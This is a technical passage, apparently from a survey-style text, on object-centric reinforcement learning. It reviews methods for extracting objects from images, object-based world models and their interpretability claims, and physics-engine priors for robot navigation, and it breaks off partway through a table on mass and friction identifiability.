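Outside a simulator, a program can't read the objects from memory. An old solution is template matching, in which a program searches the image for stored pictures of each object. *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goel, Weng and Poupart, 2018) describes an earlier agent that used this method and needed people to make a template for every object in every game. A trained detector instead uses a neural network that has learned from many labelled images. Its output is easy to read, for example "ball, $x = 80$, $y = 100$", because people chose the categories and coordinates before training.

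General segmentation models, which outline objects in images they were not specially trained on, can now do much of the labelling. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, recorded about 10,000 frames of each of nine Atari games. They used one such model, FastSAM, to outline the objects in every tenth frame and a tracker to follow them in between. They then trained a small network to predict from the screen each object's centre and size, and whether it was present. This network and the policy together took 2 milliseconds per state, while comparable agents took 50 with SPACE and 40 with slots.

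The coordinates were good in some games and poor in others. The average error was 1.4% of the screen's width or height in Pong, 5.5% in Beam Rider, 13.5% in Enduro and 16.3% in Freeway. Even in Pong, that is two or three pixels on the original screen. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to explain a decision in Pong, it misdescribed the motion of the agent's paddle, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated.

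Luo and colleagues kept training the extractor while the agent learned to play. In each of five games, this reduced the error for the objects the policy used (from 12.2% to 6.7% in Enduro), but the error over all objects rose in three of them. Someone reading the list of objects therefore cannot assume that every entry is equally reliable. FastSAM also outlines objects without naming them, so a person still has to work out, for example, that the fourth and fifth numbers belong to the agent's paddle.

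### Objects from motion

Things that move together often belong to the same object, and a network can use this to find objects without labels. Goel and colleagues did so in a system called MOREL. Their network receives two consecutive frames and predicts 20 masks, with a displacement $t_k$ for each mask and a displacement $c$ for the camera. The mask value $M^{(k)}_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the pixel at $(i, j)$ belongs to object $k$. Together they give the optical flow, which is the estimated movement of every pixel:

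$$F_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} M^{(k)}_{ij}\, t_k + c$$

The network uses this flow to warp the second frame back into the first, and training reduces the difference between the warped frame and the real first frame.

This alone does not produce readable masks. A mask value of 0.9 with a displacement of (2, −1) gives a flow of (1.8, −0.9), but so does a value of 0.09 with a displacement of (20, −10). A penalty on large masks would favour the second, absurd answer. Goel and colleagues therefore penalized the product of mask and displacement, which is the same in both cases, so shrinking the mask does not reduce the penalty.

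After training on 100,000 frames of random play, the network picked out moving objects in many games, but it also made mistakes. It split the paddle in Breakout into a left and a right part, because the middle of a plain-coloured paddle looks the same after a small movement. In Space Invaders it merged many enemies into one object because they cross the screen in formation. In Beam Rider it outlined the moving light beams, which are only decoration, and ignored the much smaller enemies. The network also couldn't use motion to find a key or a bomb that lies still, so the agent received a second network for static objects.

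MOREL improved results in 26 of 59 Atari games with one standard learning algorithm and made them worse in 3. With another algorithm, it improved results in 25 games and made them worse in 9. The policy received the 512 numbers from which the network computes the masks, combined with the output of the second network, rather than the masks themselves. The masks therefore show what information was available to the policy, but not which information it used.

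### Slots

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello et al., 2020) introduced the best-known method that needs neither labels nor motion. A neural network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $x_i$, each describing one location. Slot Attention then distributes these locations among $K$ slots $s_j$. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same learned distribution, and the method refines the slots over several rounds (three in the experiments).

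Each round begins by scoring how well every location matches every slot:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\; k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps that turn locations and slots into vectors of the same length $D$. A softmax then converts the scores of each location into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of one location add up to 1. If there are only two slots and a location scores 2 with one and 0 with the other, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. One slot can increase its share only if the other loses some, which is what researchers mean when they say slots "compete" for parts of the image.

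Next, each slot collects a weighted average of the locations it has won:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}}, \qquad u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{ij}\, v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is another learned map. If a slot holds shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in an image with three locations, their weights are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Dividing by the total keeps a slot that covers a large object from receiving a much bigger update than one that covers a small object. A small recurrent network, the same for all slots, then combines the old slot with $u_j$ to produce the new slot, and the next round begins.

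The network learns by reconstructing the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks determine how much each picture contributes to every pixel of the final image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original, without using object labels.

Locatello and colleagues compared the resulting groups of pixels with the true objects on three sets of simple synthetic scenes. The agreement was 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. These scores leave out the background, and they don't measure whether a person can read the contents of a slot.

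The main difference from a detector is that a slot has no named properties. Its mask shows where something is, and a program can compute a centre from it, but the slot itself is a list of numbers such as (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …), in which no entry is "the colour" or "the speed". The order of the slots is also random, so the ball may be in the second slot for one image and in the fifth for another. To get named properties, Locatello and colleagues trained another network on labelled scenes to predict them from each slot. Slots can therefore be learned without labels, but a person who wants to read more than an outline still needs labels or some other way to interpret the vector.

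### From pixels to a decision in 2016 and 2024

*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) presented an early agent that learned its own symbols from pixels and acted on them. It played a simple game in which a plus sign gains a point for each cross it collects and loses one for each circle. A small network learned features by compressing and redrawing 5,000 images. The program picked out the locations where these features responded strongly and grouped those with similar features into types. Each object then had a position and a type, such as "type 2", which a person could name by looking at an example.

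To follow objects from frame to frame, the program added up three scores with hand-set weights:

$$L = w_1 \frac{1}{1 + d} + w_2\, T_{ab} + w_3 \frac{1}{1 + \Delta N}$$

The first term favours detections a short distance $d$ apart. $T_{ab}$ is the learned probability that an object of type $a$ becomes type $b$, where one of the types means "does not exist". $\Delta N$ is the change in the number of neighbours. The agent then learned a separate table of action values for each pair of object types, based on the objects' relative positions.

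About 70% of the objects that Garnelo and colleagues' symbolic agent collected were crosses, whether the layout was fixed or random. DQN, the deep network approach of Mnih and colleagues, reached 100% on the fixed layout, where moving down diagonally was enough, but stayed near 50% on random ones. The symbolic agent still reached about 70% when it was trained on the fixed layout and tested on random ones. However, the images contained only three shapes on a plain background, which made the objects unusually easy to extract.

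Eight years later, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tried the same idea on Atari games. They built on SCoBots, the concept-bottleneck agents of Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, which had previously received perfect object lists. The new agent worked in five steps:

1. SPACE, with extra training on motion and on the continuity of objects over time, found boxes and a feature vector for each object.
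2. A clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into classes.
3. A tracker linked each object to the nearest one in the previous frame.
4. Fixed formulas computed relations such as distance and speed.
5. A neural policy learned to act on the relations, and another program converted it into if-then rules.

This agent uses almost no supervision, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) lists it as using none. Grandien and colleagues took the number of classes from OCAtari and used a few of its labels to name the clusters.

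The table shows average scores for the best of four configurations in each case. "True objects" come from OCAtari.

| | Pong, true objects | Pong, extracted | Boxing, true objects | Boxing, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 19.0 | 16.8 | 97.0 | 65.0 |
| If-then rules | 15.0 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 51.8 |

An agent trained on images scored 16.4 out of a maximum of 21 in Pong and 90.3 out of 100 in Boxing. Each figure comes from one training run and five test games, so the gap of 0.6 between the Pong rules is weak evidence of a real difference. Picking the best configuration also overstates how well the method works. With the full set of relations instead of a hand-picked set, the Pong rules on extracted objects lost by 7.6 points on average.

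The agent played Pong almost as well with extracted objects as with true ones, even though the extractor often missed the ball. In Boxing, where the detection scores were better, the agent lost over 30 points. Perhaps small errors in distance matter more when two boxers have to hit each other, or perhaps the tracker, which the detection test left out, mixed up the boxers at close range. Grandien and colleagues did not separate these causes. In Skiing, the extractor mistook many trees for the player. The researchers did not train an agent on this game, partly because its very late rewards already make it hard.

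The relations can also mislead readers when the extractor misses an object, because every relation that involves that object becomes zero. A distance of zero can therefore mean either that the ball is touching the paddle or that there is no ball on the list. A separate "present" entry, like the one Luo and colleagues' network predicts, would remove the ambiguity.

### Missed, merged, split and swapped objects

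A tracker can repair some extraction errors because it compares several frames. The easiest error to repair is a missed object. If the ball disappears from the list for one frame and returns further along its path, a tracker with a memory can fill the gap. Grandien and colleagues' tracker had no such memory. It deleted any object without a match and treated it as new when it came back.

Swaps happen when objects cross. Suppose ball A is at $x = 10$ and moves right by 4 per frame, while ball B is at $x = 16$ and moves left by 4. In the next frame there are balls at 14 and 12. A tracker that picks the nearest detection assigns 12 to A and 14 to B, so both appear to move at half their real speed, and nothing in the resulting list looks wrong. A tracker that first predicts each position from the last velocity puts A at 14 and B at 12, and gets both right. Grandien and colleagues suggest adding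 a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining such predictions with noisy measurements.

Merged and split objects are harder to handle. The two halves of the Breakout paddle always move together, so a tracker could join them. But the enemies in Space Invaders also move together, so the same rule would join them. Motion alone cannot distinguish one wide object from several that move in formation, at least until one of the enemies is shot.

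Some systems filter the image instead of producing a list of objects. The 2025 system described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* blacks out all pixels that don't belong to an object and gives the remaining image to an ordinary network. A reader can see which parts of the screen could have influenced the decision, but the system provides no object coordinates.

### Real video in 2025 and 2026

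Objects are hard to find in real video because it has shadows, clutter and objects that hide one another. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model from Meta, takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns an outline and an identity number for every matching object in an image or short video. Meta trained it on data with 4 million different phrases. A user can therefore name the kinds of objects the agent's state should contain without collecting any labels.

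The main score for images multiplies a score for recognizing whether the object is present by a score for outlining each instance. SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored 72.8. People fall well short of 100 partly because phrases can be ambiguous. For example, a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. On three sets of videos, SAM 3 scored between 58.0 and 69.9 on a measure that combines detection and tracking, while people scored between 70.5 and 78.4.

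In video, a detector searches every frame for objects that match the phrase, while a tracker carries the outlines of known objects forward from frame to frame. The program matches the two by overlap and treats each unmatched detection as a new object. It hides tracks that the detector rarely confirms, and from time to time it replaces the tracker's outline with a confident new detection so that tracking errors don't accumulate. Good tracking cannot make up for poor detection. On the hardest set of videos, replacing the detector with an older one reduced the full system's score from 58.0 to 30.1, while replacing the tracker with a simpler method reduced it only to 55.7.

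Specialized images remain difficult. On a collection of 100 unusual image sets, SAM 3 had an average precision of only 15.2 without extra training and 36.5 after training on a few labelled examples. An agent that must act also needs fast tracking. On a high-end processor, SAM 3 could track about five objects in video in nearly real time. Its successor, *SAM 3.1*, processes all tracked objects together, which makes it about seven times faster for 128 objects, according to its model card. Meta says this also improves accuracy in crowded scenes.

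Slot methods have also moved towards real video. According to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), SAVi extended Slot Attention to video by predicting optical flow, SAVi++ predicts depth, and STEVE works on real-world video. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels, and *QASA* (2026) says this helps it scale to real images.

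The groups that slots form are still unreliable. In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that background noise interferes with slots and that learning from single images gives inconsistent results. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that existing methods depend too much on low-level features and capture too little about shapes and meaning. For someone who can name the relevant objects, a model like SAM 3 is now the more practical way to get a readable state. Slots make more sense when nobody knows in advance which objects will matter.

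Even a perfect outline of an object leaves out much of what a robot needs. It gives the object's position in the image but not in the room, so when a ball rolls straight away from the camera, its outline only shrinks. The outline also doesn't show whether a box is full or empty.

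## How much can be read in a neural network that predicts objects?

An object list describes one moment. To predict the next one without explicit rules, an agent can train a neural network to move the objects forward in time. *Graph World Models* (2026), a survey, groups many such networks into one family because they simulate interactions between a small number of separate entities. Most of them follow the same five steps:

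1. Encode the image as one vector per object.
2. For each pair of objects, compute how one influences the other.
3. Add up the influences on each object.
4. Compute each object's next vector from its current vector, the influences on it and the agent's action.
5. Decode the new vectors into a picture.

Several recent systems use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, for the second and third steps. The transformer's attention weights control how much information passes from one object to another. Some systems leave out the fifth step. C-SWM, for example, learns without reconstructing pixels, so it produces no picture of its prediction for a person to check.

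### One step of a collision

The interaction network of Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, is an early version of this design. It takes true object states from a simulator, so it needs no image encoder. Two small neural networks do the work:

$$e_{i \to j} = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_{ij}), \qquad \hat{v}_j = f_O\Bigl(o_j,\; x_j,\; \sum_{i \neq j} e_{i \to j}\Bigr)$$

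Here $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the states of two objects, and $r_{ij}$ holds the attributes of their relation, such as how bouncy a collision between them is. The relation network $f_R$ computes the effect $e_{i \to j}$ of object $i$ on object $j$. The object network $f_O$ adds outside forces $x_j$, such as gravity, and predicts the next velocity $\hat{v}_j$. The model applies the same two networks to all objects and pairs, so it works for any number of objects.

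Suppose two balls each have a mass of 1 kg and a radius of 0.2 m. Ball A is at $x = 1.000$ m and moves right at 2 m/s. Ball B is at rest at $x = 1.399$ m, so the balls overlap by a millimetre and the simulator registers a collision. The coefficient of restitution, the share of their relative speed that remains after the collision, is 0.5. One step for ball B then looks like this:

1. The program collects the differences in position (0.399 m) and velocity (−2 m/s), the masses and sizes of both balls, and the restitution of 0.5.
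2. $f_R$ turns these values into an effect vector of 50 numbers.
3. The program adds this vector to the effects of all other objects on B, such as the walls.
4. $f_O$ combines the sum with B's own velocity and attributes. If the training went well, it returns about 1.5 m/s.
5. The program moves B for one millisecond at this speed, to $x = 1.4005$ m.

With the roles reversed, the same networks should give A a new velocity of 0.5 m/s. These values are correct because they keep the total momentum at 2 kg·m/s and halve the relative speed.

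Everything is readable in the first and last steps, but not in between. Nothing in the training makes a number in the effect vector represent a physical quantity, such as a change in velocity of +1.5 m/s. If we rotated all the effect vectors in their 50-dimensional space and undid the rotation in the first layer of $f_O$, the predictions would stay the same, and so would the penalties that Battaglia and colleagues put on large effects and large parameters. The individual numbers in the vector therefore have no fixed meaning.

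The predictions were good. In a box of bouncing balls, the mean squared error of the predicted velocities was 0.0020, compared with 0.074 when assuming that every ball keeps its velocity. Without $f_R$ the error was also 0.074, and an ordinary network that received all the data at once had an error of 0.072. A model trained on six balls had an error of 0.004 when tested on nine, about twice that of a model trained on nine.

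A variant of the network also estimated the potential energy of whole systems. For bodies under gravity, its error was 1.4, compared with 19 for an ordinary network. Battaglia and colleagues write that it "presumably" learned the formulas for gravitational and spring energy. It may have, but a small error doesn't prove this, because a network can approximate a formula closely without containing it in a form that anyone could extract.

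Later systems applied the design to images. O2P2, from *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning* (2018), planned how to rebuild a block tower from a picture of it. Without its physics network, it stacked no towers correctly. O2P2 needed masks of the objects, but OP3, from *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learned to separate objects without them. OP3 was trained only to predict how blocks fall, and it then built new towers two to three times as accurately as a video prediction model that did not separate objects.

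### Slots and segmented objects

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) combines slots with a transformer. The transformer uses one kind of attention to connect each slot with its own past and another to connect different slots at the same moment. Training reduces the errors in both the predicted slots and the images decoded from them. The agent then learns its policy on sequences of slots that the model predicts.

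The researchers tested SOLD on eight tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach, push or pick up an object. In half of the tasks the target was red, or the reddest object. In the others it was the odd one out, such as the only object with a different colour. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents with transition models, represent the whole scene at once instead of object by object. The table gives average success rates in percent.

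| Target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 89.4 |
| Odd one out | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 74.6 |

DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up red objects, so slots mostly helped when the agent had to compare objects with one another.

A person can view each slot as a picture with a mask, even for predictions 50 frames ahead, which helps in finding faults. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the slot encoder after training it on random movements, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructions. Random movements rarely lift a block, so the training data contained few examples of blocks in the air. The researchers therefore kept training the encoder while the agent learned.

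*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes OC-STORM, in which a person chooses the important objects and marks them in a few frames (6 to 12, for example). A pretrained segmentation model called Cutie then tracks these objects and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. The transition model receives these vectors and a small image of the whole screen.

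After 100,000 steps of training, OC-STORM averaged a human-normalized score of 1.35 on 26 Atari games, while STORM, the same kind of agent without object vectors, averaged 1.14. On this scale, random play is 0 and a reference human is 1. The medians were almost equal (0.44 for OC-STORM and 0.43 for STORM). In the 13 games where the segmentation models could consistently find every relevant object, OC-STORM averaged 1.86 and STORM 1.48. In the other 13, OC-STORM averaged 0.83 and STORM 0.81.

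Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model Cutie's masks instead of its vectors. People can read masks, but this version averaged only 1.07, less than STORM without any objects. The researchers attribute this to the masks' low resolution, which loses small details, and to noise that makes the masks hard to predict. The result counts against using masks as an agent's state, but it doesn't show that readable states in general perform worse. The researchers did not test a short list of coordinates, which would have avoided the resolution problem.

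To find out what the vectors contain, Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw the screen of the Atari game Boxing from the vectors of the two boxers. The redrawn screens showed where the boxers were and what they were doing, so the vectors contain this information. It is less clear whether the agent gets the information from the vectors, because it also receives the image. They kept the image because the object vectors represent walls and open spaces poorly.

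In another test, the researchers randomly replaced object vectors with zeros, and the agent played worse the more often this happened. But in those runs the agent received only object vectors and no image, so the test doesn't measure how much the full OC-STORM agent relies on its objects.

### Interaction graphs

FIOC-WM, from *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds an explicit statement of which objects are interacting. It divides the state of object $i$ into a part $d^i$ that changes, such as position and velocity, and a part $c^i$ that stays constant, such as colour and mass. Leaving out random noise, the paper assumes that

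$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with object $i$ at that moment. For ball B, this set is empty before the collision and contains A during it. The sets for all objects form a graph with an edge for each interaction, and FIOC-WM learns a new graph at every step.

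In practice, $d$ is a learned vector, so a reader needs some way to translate it. If $d$ were a velocity, $f_{\text{inter}}$ would have to return the +1.5 m/s that cannot be found in the interaction network's effect vector.

The agent also uses the graph to plan. To move a kettle from the counter to the stove, a high-level policy first selects an interaction between the arm and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. A person can read these subgoals directly. A low-level policy finds the movements to achieve them. On kitchen tasks that required new combinations of skills, FIOC-WM succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 65% for EIT, an object-based agent without a transition model, and 59% for DreamerV3. On Libero, a set of household tasks, FIOC-WM's success rate fell from 81% to 63% when the researchers assumed that all objects always interact.

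### Relevance scores

STICA, by Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, concentrates on which objects matter for a decision. A small network gives each object $k$ a "causality score" $p_k$ between 0 and 1, which changes the attention that the policy pays to the object:

$$A'_k = \frac{p_k A_k}{A_0 + \sum_{l} p_l A_l}$$

$A_k$ is the ordinary attention weight of the object, and $A_0$ is the weight of an extra token that collects the information for the decision. Suppose $A_0$ is 0.2, and a goal and an irrelevant pillar each have a weight of 0.4. If their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.33 for the extra token, 0.60 for the goal and 0.07 for the pillar. The network that estimates the value of a state has its own scores.

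Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym, where the agent sees the world from its own viewpoint. STICA's average return was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, although DreamerV3 was clearly better on the simplest task. In a separate task, where the agent had to push an object to a goal, STICA succeeded in 33% of attempts and DreamerV3 in 16%.

When the researchers removed parts of STICA on two of the Safety Gym tasks, they found that the object-based transition model alone had improved performance only marginally, while the causal attention had made a substantial difference. This suggests that the attention helps an agent ignore irrelevant objects. The researchers use "causal" to mean dependency between tokens, not causality as in causal inference. They define the score as the probability that an object is causal, but the network has no labels showing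 which objects are causal, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that it is right nine times out of ten.

### Search over slots

Two related systems use objects in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores a tree of possible action sequences, focusing on the promising ones. ObjectZero, from *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, takes slots from a frozen encoder and predicts each slot's future much as an interaction network does. It computes an influence for every pair of slots and adds them up, so its graph always connects every pair and contains no information about which objects affect which others.

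The researchers tested ObjectZero on two simulated robot tasks, touching a target with a finger and lifting a block. It did better than most of the other agents but only about as well as EfficientZeroV2, the agent it builds on, which does not use object representations. The readable parts of the state therefore neither clearly improved nor clearly reduced performance on these tasks.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov et al., June 2026) presents COMET, which combines tree search with STICA's causal attention. COMET attaches the action to each slot separately before predicting that slot's future. Versions that predicted all slots from a single action vector performed poorly, because information about every object had to pass through that vector.

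Vakhitov and colleagues compared COMET with object-based agents, including SOLD where possible, and with UniZero, which plans in a similar way but without objects. COMET had the highest average score across eight tasks early in training, when scores were rescaled by the best score on each task. It was not the best at lifting a block. They suspect the cause is the slot encoder, which sometimes merges the block with the background. A person can see this error in the slots' attention maps, a clue that an agent with one vector for the whole scene would not provide.

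### Pictures and measurements

Each of these systems makes something visible, but the evidence for its readability varies.

| System | What a person can inspect | What stays opaque | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction network | Object states and relations from the simulator | The effect vectors and both networks | None beyond accurate predictions |
| SOLD | A mask and a predicted picture for each slot, attention weights | The slot vectors and the transformer that updates them | Pictures |
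| OC-STORM | Object masks | The 2,048-number vectors and their dynamics | Redrawn Boxing screens |
| FIOC-WM | A graph of interactions, subgoals | The vectors $d$ and $c$, and the networks that update them | Measured errors for attributes and graphs |
| STICA | A mask and a picture for each slot, causality scores, attention weights | The slot vectors and the transformers | Pictures |
| ObjectZero | Attention maps of the slots | The slot vectors and the networks for pairs and objects | Pictures |
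| COMET | Attention maps, predicted sequences, causality scores | The slot vectors and the transformers | Pictures |

These papers commonly claim interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues call SOLD's attention patterns "human-interpretable", and Nishimoto and Matsubara use the same word for the influences in STICA. The ObjectZero paper says that learning objects leads to "more interpretable" representations. Only the FIOC-WM paper quantifies what its representation contains.

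In one of SOLD's pictures, the policy attends mainly to the robot and the block it has to push, and ignores the distracting objects. It also attends to the goal marker as it last appeared 15 steps earlier, before something covered it. In STICA's pictures, the value network attends only to the target, whereas a version without causal attention spreads its attention over many objects.

But a reader cannot tell from a few examples how often the attention falls on the wrong object. The target object is known in the simulator, so the researchers could have measured this by counting how often the target received the most attention over thousands of frames.

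FIOC-WM reports measurements from a simple world of coloured shapes whose true attributes are known. It uses linear probes, which predict an attribute as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probes predicted position and velocity well from the changing part $d$, and colour and shape well from the constant part $c$. Each part therefore holds roughly the information it is described as holding, but as with ordinary slots, a person needs labelled examples to read it.

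Ordinary transition models can also be inspected, since they too can produce pictures. Zhang and colleagues show a screen from the video game Hollow Knight as reconstructed by STORM, which has no objects. The background is accurate, but the player's character and the enemy are missing, and this fault is visible without slots. Separate objects still make faults easier to locate and experiments easier to run, as the Pong list did, but this advantage is smaller than the word "interpretable" suggests.

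### Does attention show what affects what?

Attention weights alone don't reliably show how much each object influences a prediction, partly because a transformer multiplies each weight by a value computed from the object. An object with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while an object with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

Attention is also harder to interpret when a network has several layers. After the first layer, the vector for a block may already contain information about the robot's gripper, so attention to "the block" in the second layer may partly be attention to the gripper. Mosbach and colleagues use attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers to trace information back to the original objects. Rollout accounts for this mixing only approximately and still leaves out the values.

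The FIOC-WM paper tested attention against the true interactions in its world of coloured shapes. It compared three ways to obtain a graph:

- **Learned masks** give each pair of objects a probability of interacting, as part of training the transition model.
- **Independence tests** remove one object from the model's input and check whether the prediction for another gets worse.
- **Attention** reads the graph from the attention weights after training.

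The score is the structural Hamming distance, which counts the differences between the learned graph and the true graph. It is rescaled here, and 0 means a perfect match.

| Objects | Learned masks | Independence tests | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Learned masks were more accurate than attention in all twelve settings, including eight with new attributes or new combinations of objects, although results varied widely between runs. Independence tests also did better than attention, except with eight objects in new combinations, where their error was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for attention. These results support the paper's conclusion that reading interactions directly from attention is insufficient.

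The learned graphs are not very reliable either. Their error triples as the number of objects rises from three to nine, and readers need the most help in crowded scenes. An error of 0.27 is also hard to judge, because most objects are not interacting at any given moment. If one in ten possible edges is real and the score is the share of possible edges that are wrong, an empty graph would score 0.10. The paper does not include an empty graph in its comparison.

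These methods can also confuse whether the model uses object A to predict object B with whether A affects B in the world. An experimenter can test whether the model uses A by removing A's effect and running the model again. In the collision above, a well-trained network would then predict that B stays at rest. Finding out whether A affects B in the world requires knowing or manipulating the world itself. Because the enemies in Space Invaders move in formation, an independence test could produce an edge between two of them although neither pushes the other.

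Relevance scores are even further from a causal account, because a score can show that an object is important without showing what it is important for. Vakhitov and colleagues describe COMET's scores as learned relevance weights rather than "independently identified causal effects". They also report that the method had no advantage in a task where the agent must push one object to a goal. They think this is because the agent reaches the goal indirectly, through a longer chain of causes than the attention captures.

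Training can force a model to use interactions between objects. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects from the model during training, so it has to infer them from the others. This greatly improved the model's answers to questions about what would have happened if something had been different. However, such training doesn't guarantee that people can read how the model uses the interactions.

Like the relational models of Xia and colleagues, even a perfect graph would show what affects what but not how. To find out what would happen to ball B if ball A were twice as heavy, a person has to change the mass in the input, run the network and trust its prediction.

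## How can a known physical model serve as an agent's model of the world?

A physics engine can predict the effect of a heavier ball without any training, because its programmers built in the laws of motion. An agent usually lacks the right numbers to put into the engine, such as the weight of a table or the friction of a floor. In *A Physics-Based Model Prior for Object-Oriented MDPs*, Scholz, Levihn and colleagues (2014) therefore kept the laws fixed and had the agent learn only these numbers.

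### A physics engine as the transition model

Their agent describes the world as objects with attributes, as the taxi agent of Diuk and colleagues did, but a physics engine takes the place of the learned rules:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{engine}(s_t, a_t; \theta) + \text{noise}$$

The state $s_t$ contains the objects' positions and velocities, and $\theta$ contains the physical parameters. *Plug and Play, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent as having beliefs about each object's inertial parameters, such as its mass, and about which physical constraints exist and their settings. A constraint limits how an object can move. For example, a fixed wheel on a shopping cart rolls forward easily but resists sideways motion, and its settings include its position on the cart.

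The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, and updates it with the observed motion $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_t p\bigl(s_{t+1} \mid \text{engine}(s_t, a_t; \theta)\bigr)$$

The result, called the posterior, has no simple formula because every evaluation involves running the engine. The agent therefore approximates it by drawing samples.

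Suppose a block slides across a level floor at 2 m/s and stops after 1 m. Friction slows it at a rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so the engine predicts a stopping distance of $v^2 / (2\mu g)$. Suppose also that the distance measurement has a standard error of 5 cm and that the prior favours no value of $\mu$. One step of a common sampling method then looks like this:

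1. The current sample is $\mu = 0.20$, for which the engine predicts 1.02 m.
2. The program proposes a nearby value at random, such as 0.22, for which the engine predicts 0.93 m.
3. The program compares the two. A measurement of 1 m is only 0.37 times as likely with 0.22 as with 0.20.
4. The program therefore moves to 0.22 with a probability of 37% and otherwise stays at 0.20. If the new value had fitted better, it would have moved there for certain.

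After thousands of such steps, the values the program has visited approximate the posterior, which here forms a narrow peak around 0.20.

Scholz and colleagues found that their agent learned much faster than agents with more general models, which have to learn from data the physics that the engine already contains. They attribute this to a bias that is "strong but appropriate" in physical environments. The bias is not appropriate when the engine cannot represent the environment. For example, if a cart has a kind of wheel that the engine cannot represent, the model will stay wrong however much data the agent collects, whereas a general regression method could still learn how the cart moves.

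Scholz's later doctoral work, summarized in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Jonathan Scholz* (2015), moved from a table-top task to a real utility cart and then to navigation among obstacles. It also added procedures for deciding when to update the robot's beliefs about the parameters. The follow-up paper, *Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with learned dynamic constraints*, presented the first planner for this kind of navigation that could handle objects whose dynamics were not fully known on a real robot.

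IEEE Spectrum's *You Can't Stop Robots With Furniture Barricades Anymore* describes a demonstration in which two tables of about 35 kg each blocked the path of a robot called Krang. The tables had casters that people could lock individually, and Krang did not know which were locked. In one run, it first tried to force its way through both tables. Whenever a table failed to move as predicted, the robot updated its physical model of that table and looked for the next best plan. A belief such as "this caster is locked" is easy to understand, and anyone can check it by looking under the table. But Krang relied on six overhead cameras and some pre-programmed ways of handling objects, so the demonstration is little evidence that the approach would work in homes or offices without such equipment.

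Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) address the same navigation problem in *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator*. They also estimate an obstacle's properties by interacting with it, but they use reinforcement learning to train the policies that choose and carry out the pushes.

### A clear name and a wrong value

We can determine the sliding block's friction coefficient from its motion, but not its mass. The friction force is $\mu m g$, and dividing it by the mass gives a deceleration of $\mu g$, which doesn't depend on $m$. A 1 kg block and a 50 kg block would both stop after a metre. A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value, so in this experiment $\mu$ is identifiable but $m$ isn't.

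Estimating the mass requires a known force. If we push the block with a force $F$, its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{F}{m} - \mu g$$

Suppose a push of 10 N gives an acceleration of 3 m/s². This measurement gives only one equation, which cannot determine two unknowns. All three rows of the following table fit this push exactly, but they predict different results for a push of 20 N.

| Mass | Friction coefficient | Acceleration at 10 N | Acceleration at 20 N |
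|---|---|---|---|
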